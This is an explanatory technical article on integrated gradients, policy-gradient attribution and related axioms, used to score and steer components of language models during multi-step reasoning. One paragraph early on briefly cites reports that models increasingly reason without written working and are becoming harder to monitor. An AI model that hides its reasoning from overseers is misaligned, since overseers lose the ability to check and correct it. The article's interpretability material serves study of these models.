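# Integrated gradients and policy-gradient attribution for explaining and steering reasoning in language models

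## Language models that reason in steps, and the question attribution answers

Attribution methods score each internal part of a neural network by how much it contributes to something the network does. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, a single layer has thousands of such parts, and the behaviour might be naming the right city, refusing a request or correctly answering a maths problem. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, scores the parts by their contribution to a single output that varies smoothly with them. Policy gradients come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, and they trace a grade for a finished text back to the many small choices that produced it. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called "integrated policy gradient", which aims to find the parts of a model that matter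 for multi-step reasoning.

This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Attribution contributes modestly to this goal by ranking the network's parts, but someone still has to work out what the top-ranked parts do.

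### One token at a time

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate a response, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end or the response reaches a length limit.

In symbols, let $x$ be the prompt and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ the tokens of the response. At step $t$ the model's input is $s_t = (x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$, that is, the prompt plus everything produced so far. The model assigns the next token the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. The probability of the whole response $\tau$ is then a product:

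$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

One complete response of this kind is called a rollout. Two rollouts from the same prompt can differ, and because every token becomes input for all the later ones, a small difference can grow. If token 40 is a minus sign where it should have been a plus, the next 500 tokens build on the minus sign. Some experimenters avoid random sampling by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), so each prompt gives only one response.

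A chain of reasoning is the part of a rollout that comes before the final answer. Each step can use the intermediate results written before it. Li and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned from the reasoning of a much larger one. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", the model first said the word had 8 letters, then 9, then 10, writing "wait" at almost every turn, and ended with the wrong answer, 2.

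Language models are moving away from doing one quick computation per token. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that its models can compute for longer before each reasoning token. People look inside models because the written steps are an incomplete record of the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that oversight is getting harder. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, problems that take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that take such a student about 6 minutes.

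"Reasoning behaviour" can mean any property of a rollout that can be expressed as a number. One is correctness, scored 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Another is length in tokens. Li and colleagues call the first "reasoning capability" and the second "reasoning strength". A third is backtracking, where the response returns to an earlier step to check or abandon it, which can be measured by counting the passages that do so. A reward model, which is a separate network, can also grade the response on a continuous scale. The number assigned to a finished rollout is called its outcome signal, usually written $J(\tau)$. These measures need not rise and fall together. For example, the strawberry response backtracked constantly but still gave the wrong answer.

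### The components

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from the vector that leaves the last layer. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as a passive channel through which the layers pass information. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the small open maths model used in most of Li and colleagues' experiments, the vector has 1,536 entries.

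A single entry, or coordinate, of that vector is the simplest thing to score. Li and colleagues call these coordinates "neurons", though many other researchers use that word only for the units inside the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the block in each layer that processes every token position separately. Each layer's other main block consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. There are far fewer heads than neurons, so examining them all is easy, but each head outputs a whole vector, and Mueller and colleagues note that heads nearly always play several roles at once.

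The same problem arises with neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, and Mueller and colleagues give the example of one that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A likely reason is that a network can represent far more concepts than it has coordinates, as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. It can do so by giving each concept its own direction in the vector space, which combines many coordinates.

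A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is an auxiliary network that takes the 1,536 numbers, computes 24,576 new ones from them, keeps the largest 32, sets the rest to zero and tries to rebuild the original vector from those 32. It is trained to reduce the squared error of the rebuilt vector. Each of the 24,576 slots is an SAE feature, and ideally it stands for something a person can name. The rebuilt vector never matches perfectly, so Li and colleagues add the leftover error back whenever they edit a feature, which ensures that the edit changes only that feature's contribution. A more basic drawback is that the features come from a second training run and are not parts of the original model, so a different SAE could decompose the same vector differently.

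"Component" is a convenient word for any of the four: a residual-stream coordinate, an MLP neuron, an attention head or an SAE feature.

### Changing a component and measuring the result

Researchers intervene on components to establish their role, because observation alone is not enough. A feature that activates whenever the word "wait" appears may help cause the backtracking, or it may only detect a word that something else caused.

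The crudest intervention is ablation, which replaces the component's value with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching is more selective because it takes the replacement value from another input. Suppose one prompt ends "Anna has 7 apples and buys 5 more" and another ends "buys 2 more". A researcher runs the model on the second prompt, saves the value of one component, then runs the first prompt with the saved value in place of the original. If the probability of "12" falls and that of "9" rises, the component carries information about how many apples Anna bought.

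Causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics, makes this exact. The component is a mediator, something that lies on the path from input to output. Let $m$ be the output measure, $x$ the input, $z_1$ the component's natural value and $z_2$ the replacement. The component's indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where $do$ means that the researcher sets the value by force and lets everything downstream recompute. The total effect is the change in output when the input itself changes. The direct effect is the part of that change that does not pass through the component.

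A toy example shows how the total, indirect and direct effects are related. Let $z = 2x$ be the component and $y = 3z + x$ the output, and compare $x = 1$ with $x = 0$. At $x = 1$, $z$ is 2 and $y$ is 7. At $x = 0$ both are 0, so the total effect is 7. Forcing $z$ to 0 while $x$ stays at 1 lowers the output from 7 to 1, an indirect effect of 6. Setting $x$ to 0 while $z$ stays at 2 lowers it from 7 to 6, a direct effect of 1. The indirect and direct effects add up to the total because the example is linear. In a real network, where components interact, they usually don't.

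Attribution scores are meant to approximate the indirect effect, which depends on the replacement value. If a component is never zero in normal use, the effect measured by setting it to zero partly reflects damage from an unusual input. A small indirect effect also doesn't prove that the component had no role. Mueller and colleagues report that when researchers ablate some attention heads, other heads compensate.

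For a reasoning task, the output measure is the average outcome signal over rollouts, such as the share of correct answers, rather than the probability of one word. This average is computed with the component altered at every token of every response.

### Which component, when, and what if

The question "did this component matter?" hides at least two others.

A component has a value at each token. It may be crucial at token 30, where the response sets up an equation, but irrelevant at token 300. Changing the component throughout the response shows only its overall effect. To find out when it mattered, a researcher has to change it over a limited span of tokens.

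To control a model, we also need to know what happens when we change a component. Steering means changing activations while the model generates text, without changing its weights. One form multiplies chosen components by a factor $\gamma$, so that $h$ becomes $\gamma h$; another adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues steered the strawberry example by multiplying a single coordinate in layer 20 by 1.1, and the new response ended with the right answer, 3. One transcript is weak evidence, since almost any small change to the activations can lead to a different response.

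Ablation can show that a component matters, but not what steering it will do. It compares the component's normal value with zero, while steering usually raises the value above normal, a range that ablation doesn't test. A model may therefore need a component to perform well and still not improve when that component is amplified.

### What direct measurement costs

Measuring the indirect effect of every component directly would require generating a very large number of tokens. One layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct has 1,536 coordinates, and MATH-500 has 500 competition maths problems, so one altered rollout per coordinate per problem makes 768,000 rollouts. Li and colleagues give the average response on this set as roughly 550 tokens, for a total of about 422 million. The distilled DeepSeek model averages roughly 4,000 tokens per response, so the same number of rollouts would take about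 3 billion tokens.

That takes a lot of computation but is possible. At an assumed 5,000 tokens a second on one graphics processor (GPU), the smaller sweep would take about a day. The results would be nearly useless, though, because each accuracy figure would rest on only 500 right-or-wrong results. The unaltered model gets 63% of the problems right, and at that accuracy the difference between two runs of 500 rollouts has a standard error (the typical size of a chance gap) of about 3 percentage points, if the rollouts are independent. When Li and colleagues amplified a whole selected set of coordinates, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so the effect of a single coordinate is presumably much smaller than the noise. With 1,536 coordinates under test, about 70 would show a gap of more than two standard errors by chance alone.

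More rollouts per problem shrink the noise, but only with the square root of their number:

| Rollouts per coordinate and problem | Total rollouts | Tokens at 550 each | Tokens at 4,000 each | Standard error of an accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768,000 | 0.42 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 7.7 million | 4.2 billion | 31 billion | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 77 million | 42 billion | 307 billion | 0.3 points |

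At the assumed speed, the computation in the bottom row would take about 98 days on one GPU for the short responses and nearly two years for the long ones. Greedy decoding would remove the sampling noise, but each measurement would then cover only one path through each problem, and a tiny change might flip that path's outcome either way.

All this computation is for one layer. Li and colleagues intervene on layers 20 to 26, which multiplies the computation by 7, and testing SAE features instead of coordinates multiplies it by 16. Finding the token at which a component mattered could multiply it by hundreds. Some coordinates might matter only in pairs, and a single layer has more than a million pairs. Li and colleagues call direct estimation prohibitive for long rollouts. Even for the reference measurement in their own tests, they ablated random groups of coordinates instead of single ones.

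Gradients reduce the computation needed. The gradient of an output $m$ with respect to an activation $h_i$, written $\partial m / \partial h_i$, is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. If $h_i$ is 2 and the gradient is 0.5, then raising $h_i$ to 2.1 should raise the output by about 0.05. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to adjust them, while attribution keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients with respect to the activations on a given input. A backward pass, as used in training, computes these gradients for all 1,536 coordinates at once.

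Multiplying the gradient by the size of a proposed change estimates the indirect effect without any intervention. In the example, ablating $h_i$ from 2 to 0 should lower the output by about 2 × 0.5 = 1. Attribution patching approximates activation patching in this way, and Mueller and colleagues note that the number of passes through the model then no longer grows with the number of components. Policy gradients extend the idea to outcomes that depend on sampled text. Li and colleagues' attribution on the Qwen model took 2 hours on a single GPU.

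Mueller and colleagues also warn that such estimates are not causal evidence and are not always accurate. A gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the current value, but an ablation makes a larger change. If the output has levelled off by the time $h_i$ reaches 2, the gradient there is close to zero, and so is the estimate, no matter how far the output would fall if $h_i$ were set to 0.

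## Integrated gradients: the formula, the axioms and their limits

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how a levelled-off output misleads the gradient, using a network with a single input:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore equals 0 at $x = 0$, rises with slope 1 until $x$ reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2 and the reference point for comparison is 0, the output has risen from 0 to 1. Since $x$ is the only input, it should get all the credit. But the slope at 2 is zero, so multiplying it by the change in $x$ gives a score of 0. Researchers call this effect saturation.

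### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients collects the gradient at every point between the reference point $x'$ and the input $x$, and not only at the end. Each point on the straight line between them has the form $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The score of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

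The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the coordinate moved. In the example, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 while $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 1/2. The distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the function's output.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into $m$ equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each one:

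$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With ten steps, this formula uses the slopes at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. The first four slopes are 1. The fifth point, 1.0, is at the kink, where software usually takes the slope of ReLU to be 0, and the remaining five slopes are 0. The average is 0.4, so the score is 0.8, which is 20% too low. Twenty steps give 0.9 and a hundred give 0.98. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step gives exactly 1 with ten steps, because five of the ten midpoints are below the kink.

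Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the true integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding up the scores, comparing the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and using more steps if the two differ. This check is useful, but it can miss errors that cancel in the total.

### What the axioms require

There is no answer key for attribution. One obvious test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores from an image and see how far the model's output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a surprising result could come from the unnatural image, from a badly behaved model or from the attribution method, and they found no test that could separate these. They therefore listed properties, or axioms, that a sensible method ought to have. Writing $A_i(x, x', F)$ for the score a method gives coordinate $i$, the axioms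 are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and reference point differ in one coordinate only, and the outputs differ, that coordinate gets a non-zero score | $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$ imply $A_i(x,x',F) \neq 0$ |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A coordinate with no effect on the function gets zero | $\partial F/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere implies $A_i(x,x',F) = 0$ |
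| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | $F(z) = G(z)$ for all $z$ implies $A(x,x',F) = A(x,x',G)$ |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores | $A(x,x',aF + bG) = aA(x,x',F) + bA(x,x',G)$ |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | $\sum_i A_i(x,x',F) = F(x) - F(x')$ |
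| Symmetry | If swapping two coordinates never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference point, they get equal scores | $F(\dots z_i \dots z_j \dots) = F(\dots z_j \dots z_i \dots)$ for all $z$, with $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, implies $A_i = A_j$ |

The plain gradient breaks sensitivity (a), as the ReLU example shows. Some well-known methods, including DeepLIFT, break implementation invariance. DeepLIFT replaces the gradient at each layer with a finite difference between the input and the reference point. The networks $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), with a reference point of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5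 and −0.5 for both.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $\phi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) &= \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \\
&= \int_0^1 \phi'(\alpha)\,d\alpha \\
&= \phi(1) - \phi(0) = F(x) - F(x')
\end{aligned}$$

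The second line is the chain rule. Sensitivity (a) also follows, because when the input and baseline differ in only one coordinate, every other coordinate has a zero in front of its integral, so the whole change in output is attributed to the one that differs.

Completeness also gives the scores a unit. In a chemistry model that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, pairs of atoms with a bond between them accounted for 46% of the score for one molecule, and all other pairs for −3%. Such percentages would mean little if the scores didn't add up to anything. (The sum rule covers a single differentiable output, and outcomes that depend on sampled text need a different argument.)

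The 2017 paper's proof of completeness has a gap for networks that aren't differentiable everywhere. It assumes only that $F$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this isn't enough. For example, the Cantor staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so its gradients add up to 0. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness stays under a fixed bound, which covers common networks, provided the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. The last condition fails for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the partial derivatives exist nowhere, so integrated gradients is undefined.

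### Other paths and the claim of uniqueness

The straight line is only one way to get from the reference point to the input. A path method integrates the gradient along any chosen route $\gamma(t)$ from $x'$ to $x$:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x, x', F) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\,dt$$

The choice of path changes the scores even for a function as simple as $F = x_1 x_2$, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along the straight line, both coordinates equal $\alpha$, so the slope in each direction is also $\alpha$ and each coordinate scores 1/2. If $x_1$ instead rises to 1 while $x_2$ is still 0, the product stays at 0 and $x_1$ scores 0. The rise in $x_2$ then takes the product from 0 to 1, so $x_2$ scores 1. Lerma and Lucas describe the scores as areas in the unit square, where $x_1$ scores the area under the path and $x_2$ scores the area above it. The two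 areas always add up to 1, so completeness doesn't determine which path to use.

To argue for the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then claimed that, among paths, only the straight line also satisfies symmetry.

Integrated gradients builds on work in economics about sharing costs. Suppose several towns share a water system whose total cost depends on how much each one uses. The Aumann-Shapley rule of 1974 increases all the demands in proportion from zero to their actual levels, and charges each town for the cost that its extra units add along the way. If $F$ is the cost, $x$ the demands and $x'$ zero, this is the integrated gradients formula. In 2004, Eric Friedman proved that only path methods, or averages of them, satisfy the corresponding axioms for cost sharing,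 and the 2017 integrated gradients paper applied his theorem to neural networks.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. Friedman assumed that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so negative scores have to be allowed, but this also allows some strange methods. For example, take $x_1 x_2$ again and a path that goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), up to (1, 1), back to (0, 1), down to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1) again. The scores are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They add up to 1, and the method satisfies the four axioms. But raising $x_1$ never lowers the product anywhere in the square, so a score of −1 makes little sense, and no average of paths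 along which the inputs never decrease could produce it.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if no move from the reference point towards the input lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are averages over paths on which each coordinate moves in only one direction. To prove this for smooth functions, they add a linear function to $F$. The slopes of $F$ are bounded within a bounded region, so a steep enough linear function makes the sum non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets them subtract the linear function's scores.

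The second step also had a problem, because the symmetry axiom applies only when the two coordinates start out equal and end up equal. A path can therefore be straight in those cases and bend in all others. Lerma and Lucas construct one that is straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1) but follows $(t^2,\ t + t^2)$ from (0, 0) to (1, 2). For $x_1 x_2$, the curved path gives scores of 7/6 and 5/6, where the straight line gives 1 and 1. They call the example artificial and still recommend the straight line because it is the simplest path that works.

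*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives a better justification by combining symmetry with affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when an input's units change, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape whatever its endpoints are, because a change of units can map any start and finish onto (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1). Between those two points, all the coordinates start equal and end equal, so symmetry forces them to move together along a straight line. A change of units keeps the line straight, so the path is straight between any endpoints. Among methods that use a single path that never doubles back, only integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

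Their other results don't assume a path. In one, integrated gradients is the only attribution method for smooth functions that satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and a new axiom called symmetric monotonicity. This axiom requires, roughly, that if one input's slope is never greater than another's, its score per unit of movement can't be greater either. Another result starts from products of powers, such as $x_1^{100} x_2$. With a reference point of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the total and $x_2$ 1/101, in proportion to the exponents.

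The best-known alternative, the Shapley value, gives them half each. It switches the coordinates from reference value to input value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that it satisfies their axioms, since it is an average over many paths. They compared the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the result, and the Shapley value splits it evenly. They called preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to the Shapley value was the amount of computation, since $n$ coordinates have $n!$ orders.

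The uniqueness theorems are sound, but each rests on an axiom that someone could reasonably reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and they regard their axioms as a guide to when integrated gradients is the right choice. Attribution methods disagree on more than toy functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

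### Choosing the reference point

Even with a straight-line path, the scores depend on where the path starts. For the same $F = x_1 x_2$ and input (1, 1), if the reference point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), $x_1$ scores 0 because it doesn't change, and $x_2$ scores 1. Starting from (0, 1) reverses the scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference point where the output is near zero, but all three meet that condition here, with outputs of exactly zero. They also want the reference point to carry no signal, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero word vectors. A reference point like this can still give misleading scores. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird. With a black image as the reference point, every black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets a score of zero, however much the bird's colour mattered. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*,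 find no consensus on which reference point is best.

One reply is that the right reference point depends on the question. Scores computed from (0, 0) divide the credit for having both inputs instead of neither, while scores computed from (1, 0) measure what $x_2$ added once $x_1$ was there. Both are correct, so anyone who reports scores should also report the reference point. On this view, a good reference point is a meaningful alternative to the actual input, like the second shopping prompt in the apples example. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) discusses such alternatives for medical data and explains that the gradients are still necessary because subtracting the alternative from the input highlights every pixel that changed, including those with a negligible effect on the model.

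Another reply is to average the scores over many reference points, for example over the training data. Completeness then holds in a modified form, with the scores adding up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the reference points. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over reference points on the line from $x'$ to $x$, and shows that the total falls short of $F(x) - F(x')$ by the average output at the sampled points minus $F(x')$. In the ReLU example, with reference points spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average output is 0.75, so $x$ scores only 0.25 even though it caused the whole rise of 1. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one reference point, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

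### Unrealistic inputs and noisy gradients

The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which a vision model can probably handle, but the midpoint between the zero vector and a word's vector needn't correspond to any word. The integral weights the gradients at such points as heavily as any others, even though training may never have shaped the model's behaviour there.

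Many researchers have therefore tried other paths. *FRInGe* (2026) lists several. One gradually blurs the image instead of darkening it, another follows a curve through images that a generative model has learned to produce, and a third follows the shortest route when distance is measured by the model's sensitivity. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), changing the path preserves completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance, and may break only symmetry.

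Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, treat the choice of path separately from the division of credit. They prove that once the path is fixed, a few natural axioms leave only one way to divide credit along it, provided the functions are varied enough. To choose the path, they look for the flow that turns a reference distribution, such as random noise, into the distribution of real inputs with the least total motion. In the ideal case, each path in that flow is a straight line, and the method reduces to integrated gradients with a reference point matched to each input.

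That result gives some support to the straight-line path, though the points between the reference point and the input can still look nothing like real data. A more practical defence is that the alternatives have the same weakness. The Shapley value evaluates the model on combinations that take some features from the input and the rest from the reference point, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect these can be very unlike the training data. Ablation can also give a model unusual inputs.

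Another criticism of integrated gradients is that its scores are noisy. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) argue in *Integrated Decision Gradients* that the noise comes from the saturated parts of the path, where the output has stopped changing. With one input, a flat stretch adds nothing to the score, but with many inputs, large individual slopes can cancel out and leave the output flat. Suppose two inputs each move by 1 over the whole path, and their slopes over its last tenth are +5 and −5. The output doesn't change over that tenth, but one score gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.5. Over thousands of pixels, contributions like these can obscure the ones that matter.

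Walker and colleagues weight each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point, so flat stretches no longer count. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, they tested the method by removing or restoring pixels in order of score, and it beat integrated gradients and three of its variants on three models. But the weighting breaks completeness. For the ReLU function, the attribution is 2 although the output changes by only 1. They claim that their method keeps the axioms when both the path and the function only rise, but this example meets those conditions. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) tries to reduce the same noise by choosing a path that moves the coordinates with the smallest slopes first. It is still a path method, and the paper proves that it preserves symmetry.

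A defender can reply that the noise is real. The function does have slopes of +5 and −5 on that stretch, and a method that hides them gives a cleaner but inaccurate picture of what the network computes. Lundstrom and colleagues add some support by proving that the scores change gradually if the model's gradient does. In networks with ReLU or max units, though, a small change in the input can change the scores abruptly.

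### Impossibility theorems

The most serious objection is to completeness, because a complete method's scores may not show how the output would change if we raised an input a little. Suppose a function $F$ has one input, equal to 2, and a reference point of 0. Any complete method must give that input a score of $F(2) - F(0)$. If $F(0) = 0$ and $F(2) = 1$, the score is 1 whether $F$ is rising, falling or flat at 2. The same problem occurs with more inputs when the function is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, because integrated gradients gives each input the change in its own term.

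Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Choose an input and two different ways a model might behave near it, for instance with the output rising or falling in some coordinate. A test looks only at the attribution scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let $\mathrm{Sens}$ be the probability that the test correctly detects the first behaviour, and $\mathrm{Spec}$ the probability that it correctly rules it out when the model has the second, each taken for the worst model in the class. For any complete and linear method, every such test satisfies

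$$\mathrm{Spec} \leq 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rising" with probability $p$ has $\mathrm{Sens} = p$ and $\mathrm{Spec} = 1 - p$, so no test can do better than random guessing. The theorem covers both integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values. It assumes that the reference point lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the class of models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with suitable values elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

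Defenders can fairly reply that the guarantee fails for the worst model in the class, which a particular trained network may not resemble at all. The theorem also concerns behaviour close to the input, while integrated gradients was designed to account for the whole change from the reference point. The plain gradient is better for predicting local behaviour. At $x = 2$ in the ReLU example, the gradient of 0 correctly predicts that raising $x$ to 2.2 won't change the output, while someone might wrongly infer from the integrated gradients score of 1 that it will. This matters to anyone who wants to amplify a component and not just explain it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first choosing a concrete question, then, where possible, answering it directly by running the model on changed inputs.

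People often want an explanation to show how to get a better outcome, such as a loan approval, and also want similar cases to get similar explanations. Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always do both. For example, the easiest route to approval may switch from earning more to owing less between two nearly identical applicants, so their scores have to differ sharply. The paper includes a counterexample for integrated gradients. It also considers avoiding the conflict by letting a method return a set of attributions instead of one.

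*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no single ranking of them can be faithful to the models, remain stable from one model to the next and put every pair of features in order. Several models may fit the data equally well, with one relying mostly on the first of two correlated features and another on the second. The proof is four lines long and has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem is a problem for someone who wants to learn about the world from whichever model training happened to produce. It is less of a problem for someone studying one language model with fixed weights, because a ranking of that model's parts doesn't have to hold for any other model.

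## Integrated gradients for components inside the network

Integrated gradients moves every input from its reference value to its actual value at a constant rate. The network computes its internal activations from the input, so an activation may change abruptly, stay constant or reverse direction as the input moves. Scoring an activation therefore requires deciding whether to vary the input or set the activation directly, and how to combine the gradients with the activation's changes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare three versions and warn that methods for internal components needn't satisfy the original axioms.

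### Conductance and two relatives

Conductance moves the input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined it by splitting each input's integrated gradient with the chain rule and keeping the part that passes through the component $y$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

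This is slow to compute, because it needs the derivative of $y$ with respect to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, moved the sum inside the integral. The sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ over all inputs is simply the rate at which $y$ changes as $\alpha$ grows, so

$$\mathrm{Cond}_y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\,\Big(y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\Big)$$

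where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$th of $n$ evenly spaced points on the line from $x'$ to $x$. The formula multiplies each gradient by the step that the activation has just taken.

The result is a path method applied to a hidden layer, so it keeps completeness, meaning that the scores of all the components in one layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The sum has to cover everything that carries information past that depth, which in a transformer is every coordinate of the residual stream at every token position. The MLP neurons of a single layer account for only part of this difference, since the residual stream also carries information around them.

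Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also move the input, but they average the gradient first and multiply by the total change in the activation afterwards. Arora and colleagues call this version IG-inputs:

$$\mathrm{IGinp}_y(x) = \big(y(x) - y(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial y}\,d\alpha$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) leaves the input at $x$ and moves the activation itself, a version known as IG-activations:

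$$\mathrm{IGact}_y(x) = \big(y(x) - y(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x;\, do(y = y_\alpha)\big)}{\partial y}\,d\alpha, \qquad y_\alpha = y(x') + \alpha\big(y(x) - y(x')\big)$$

These versions give different scores on two toy networks. In the first, $y = x^2$ and $F = y^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1, so the output rises by 1. Conductance and IG-activations both give $y$ a score of 1. IG-inputs gives 2/3, because it weights the gradient $2y$ equally at every point on the line from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, and $y$ is small for most of that line. Arora and colleagues regard IG-inputs as a reasonable approximation to conductance only when the activation changes at a fairly steady rate.

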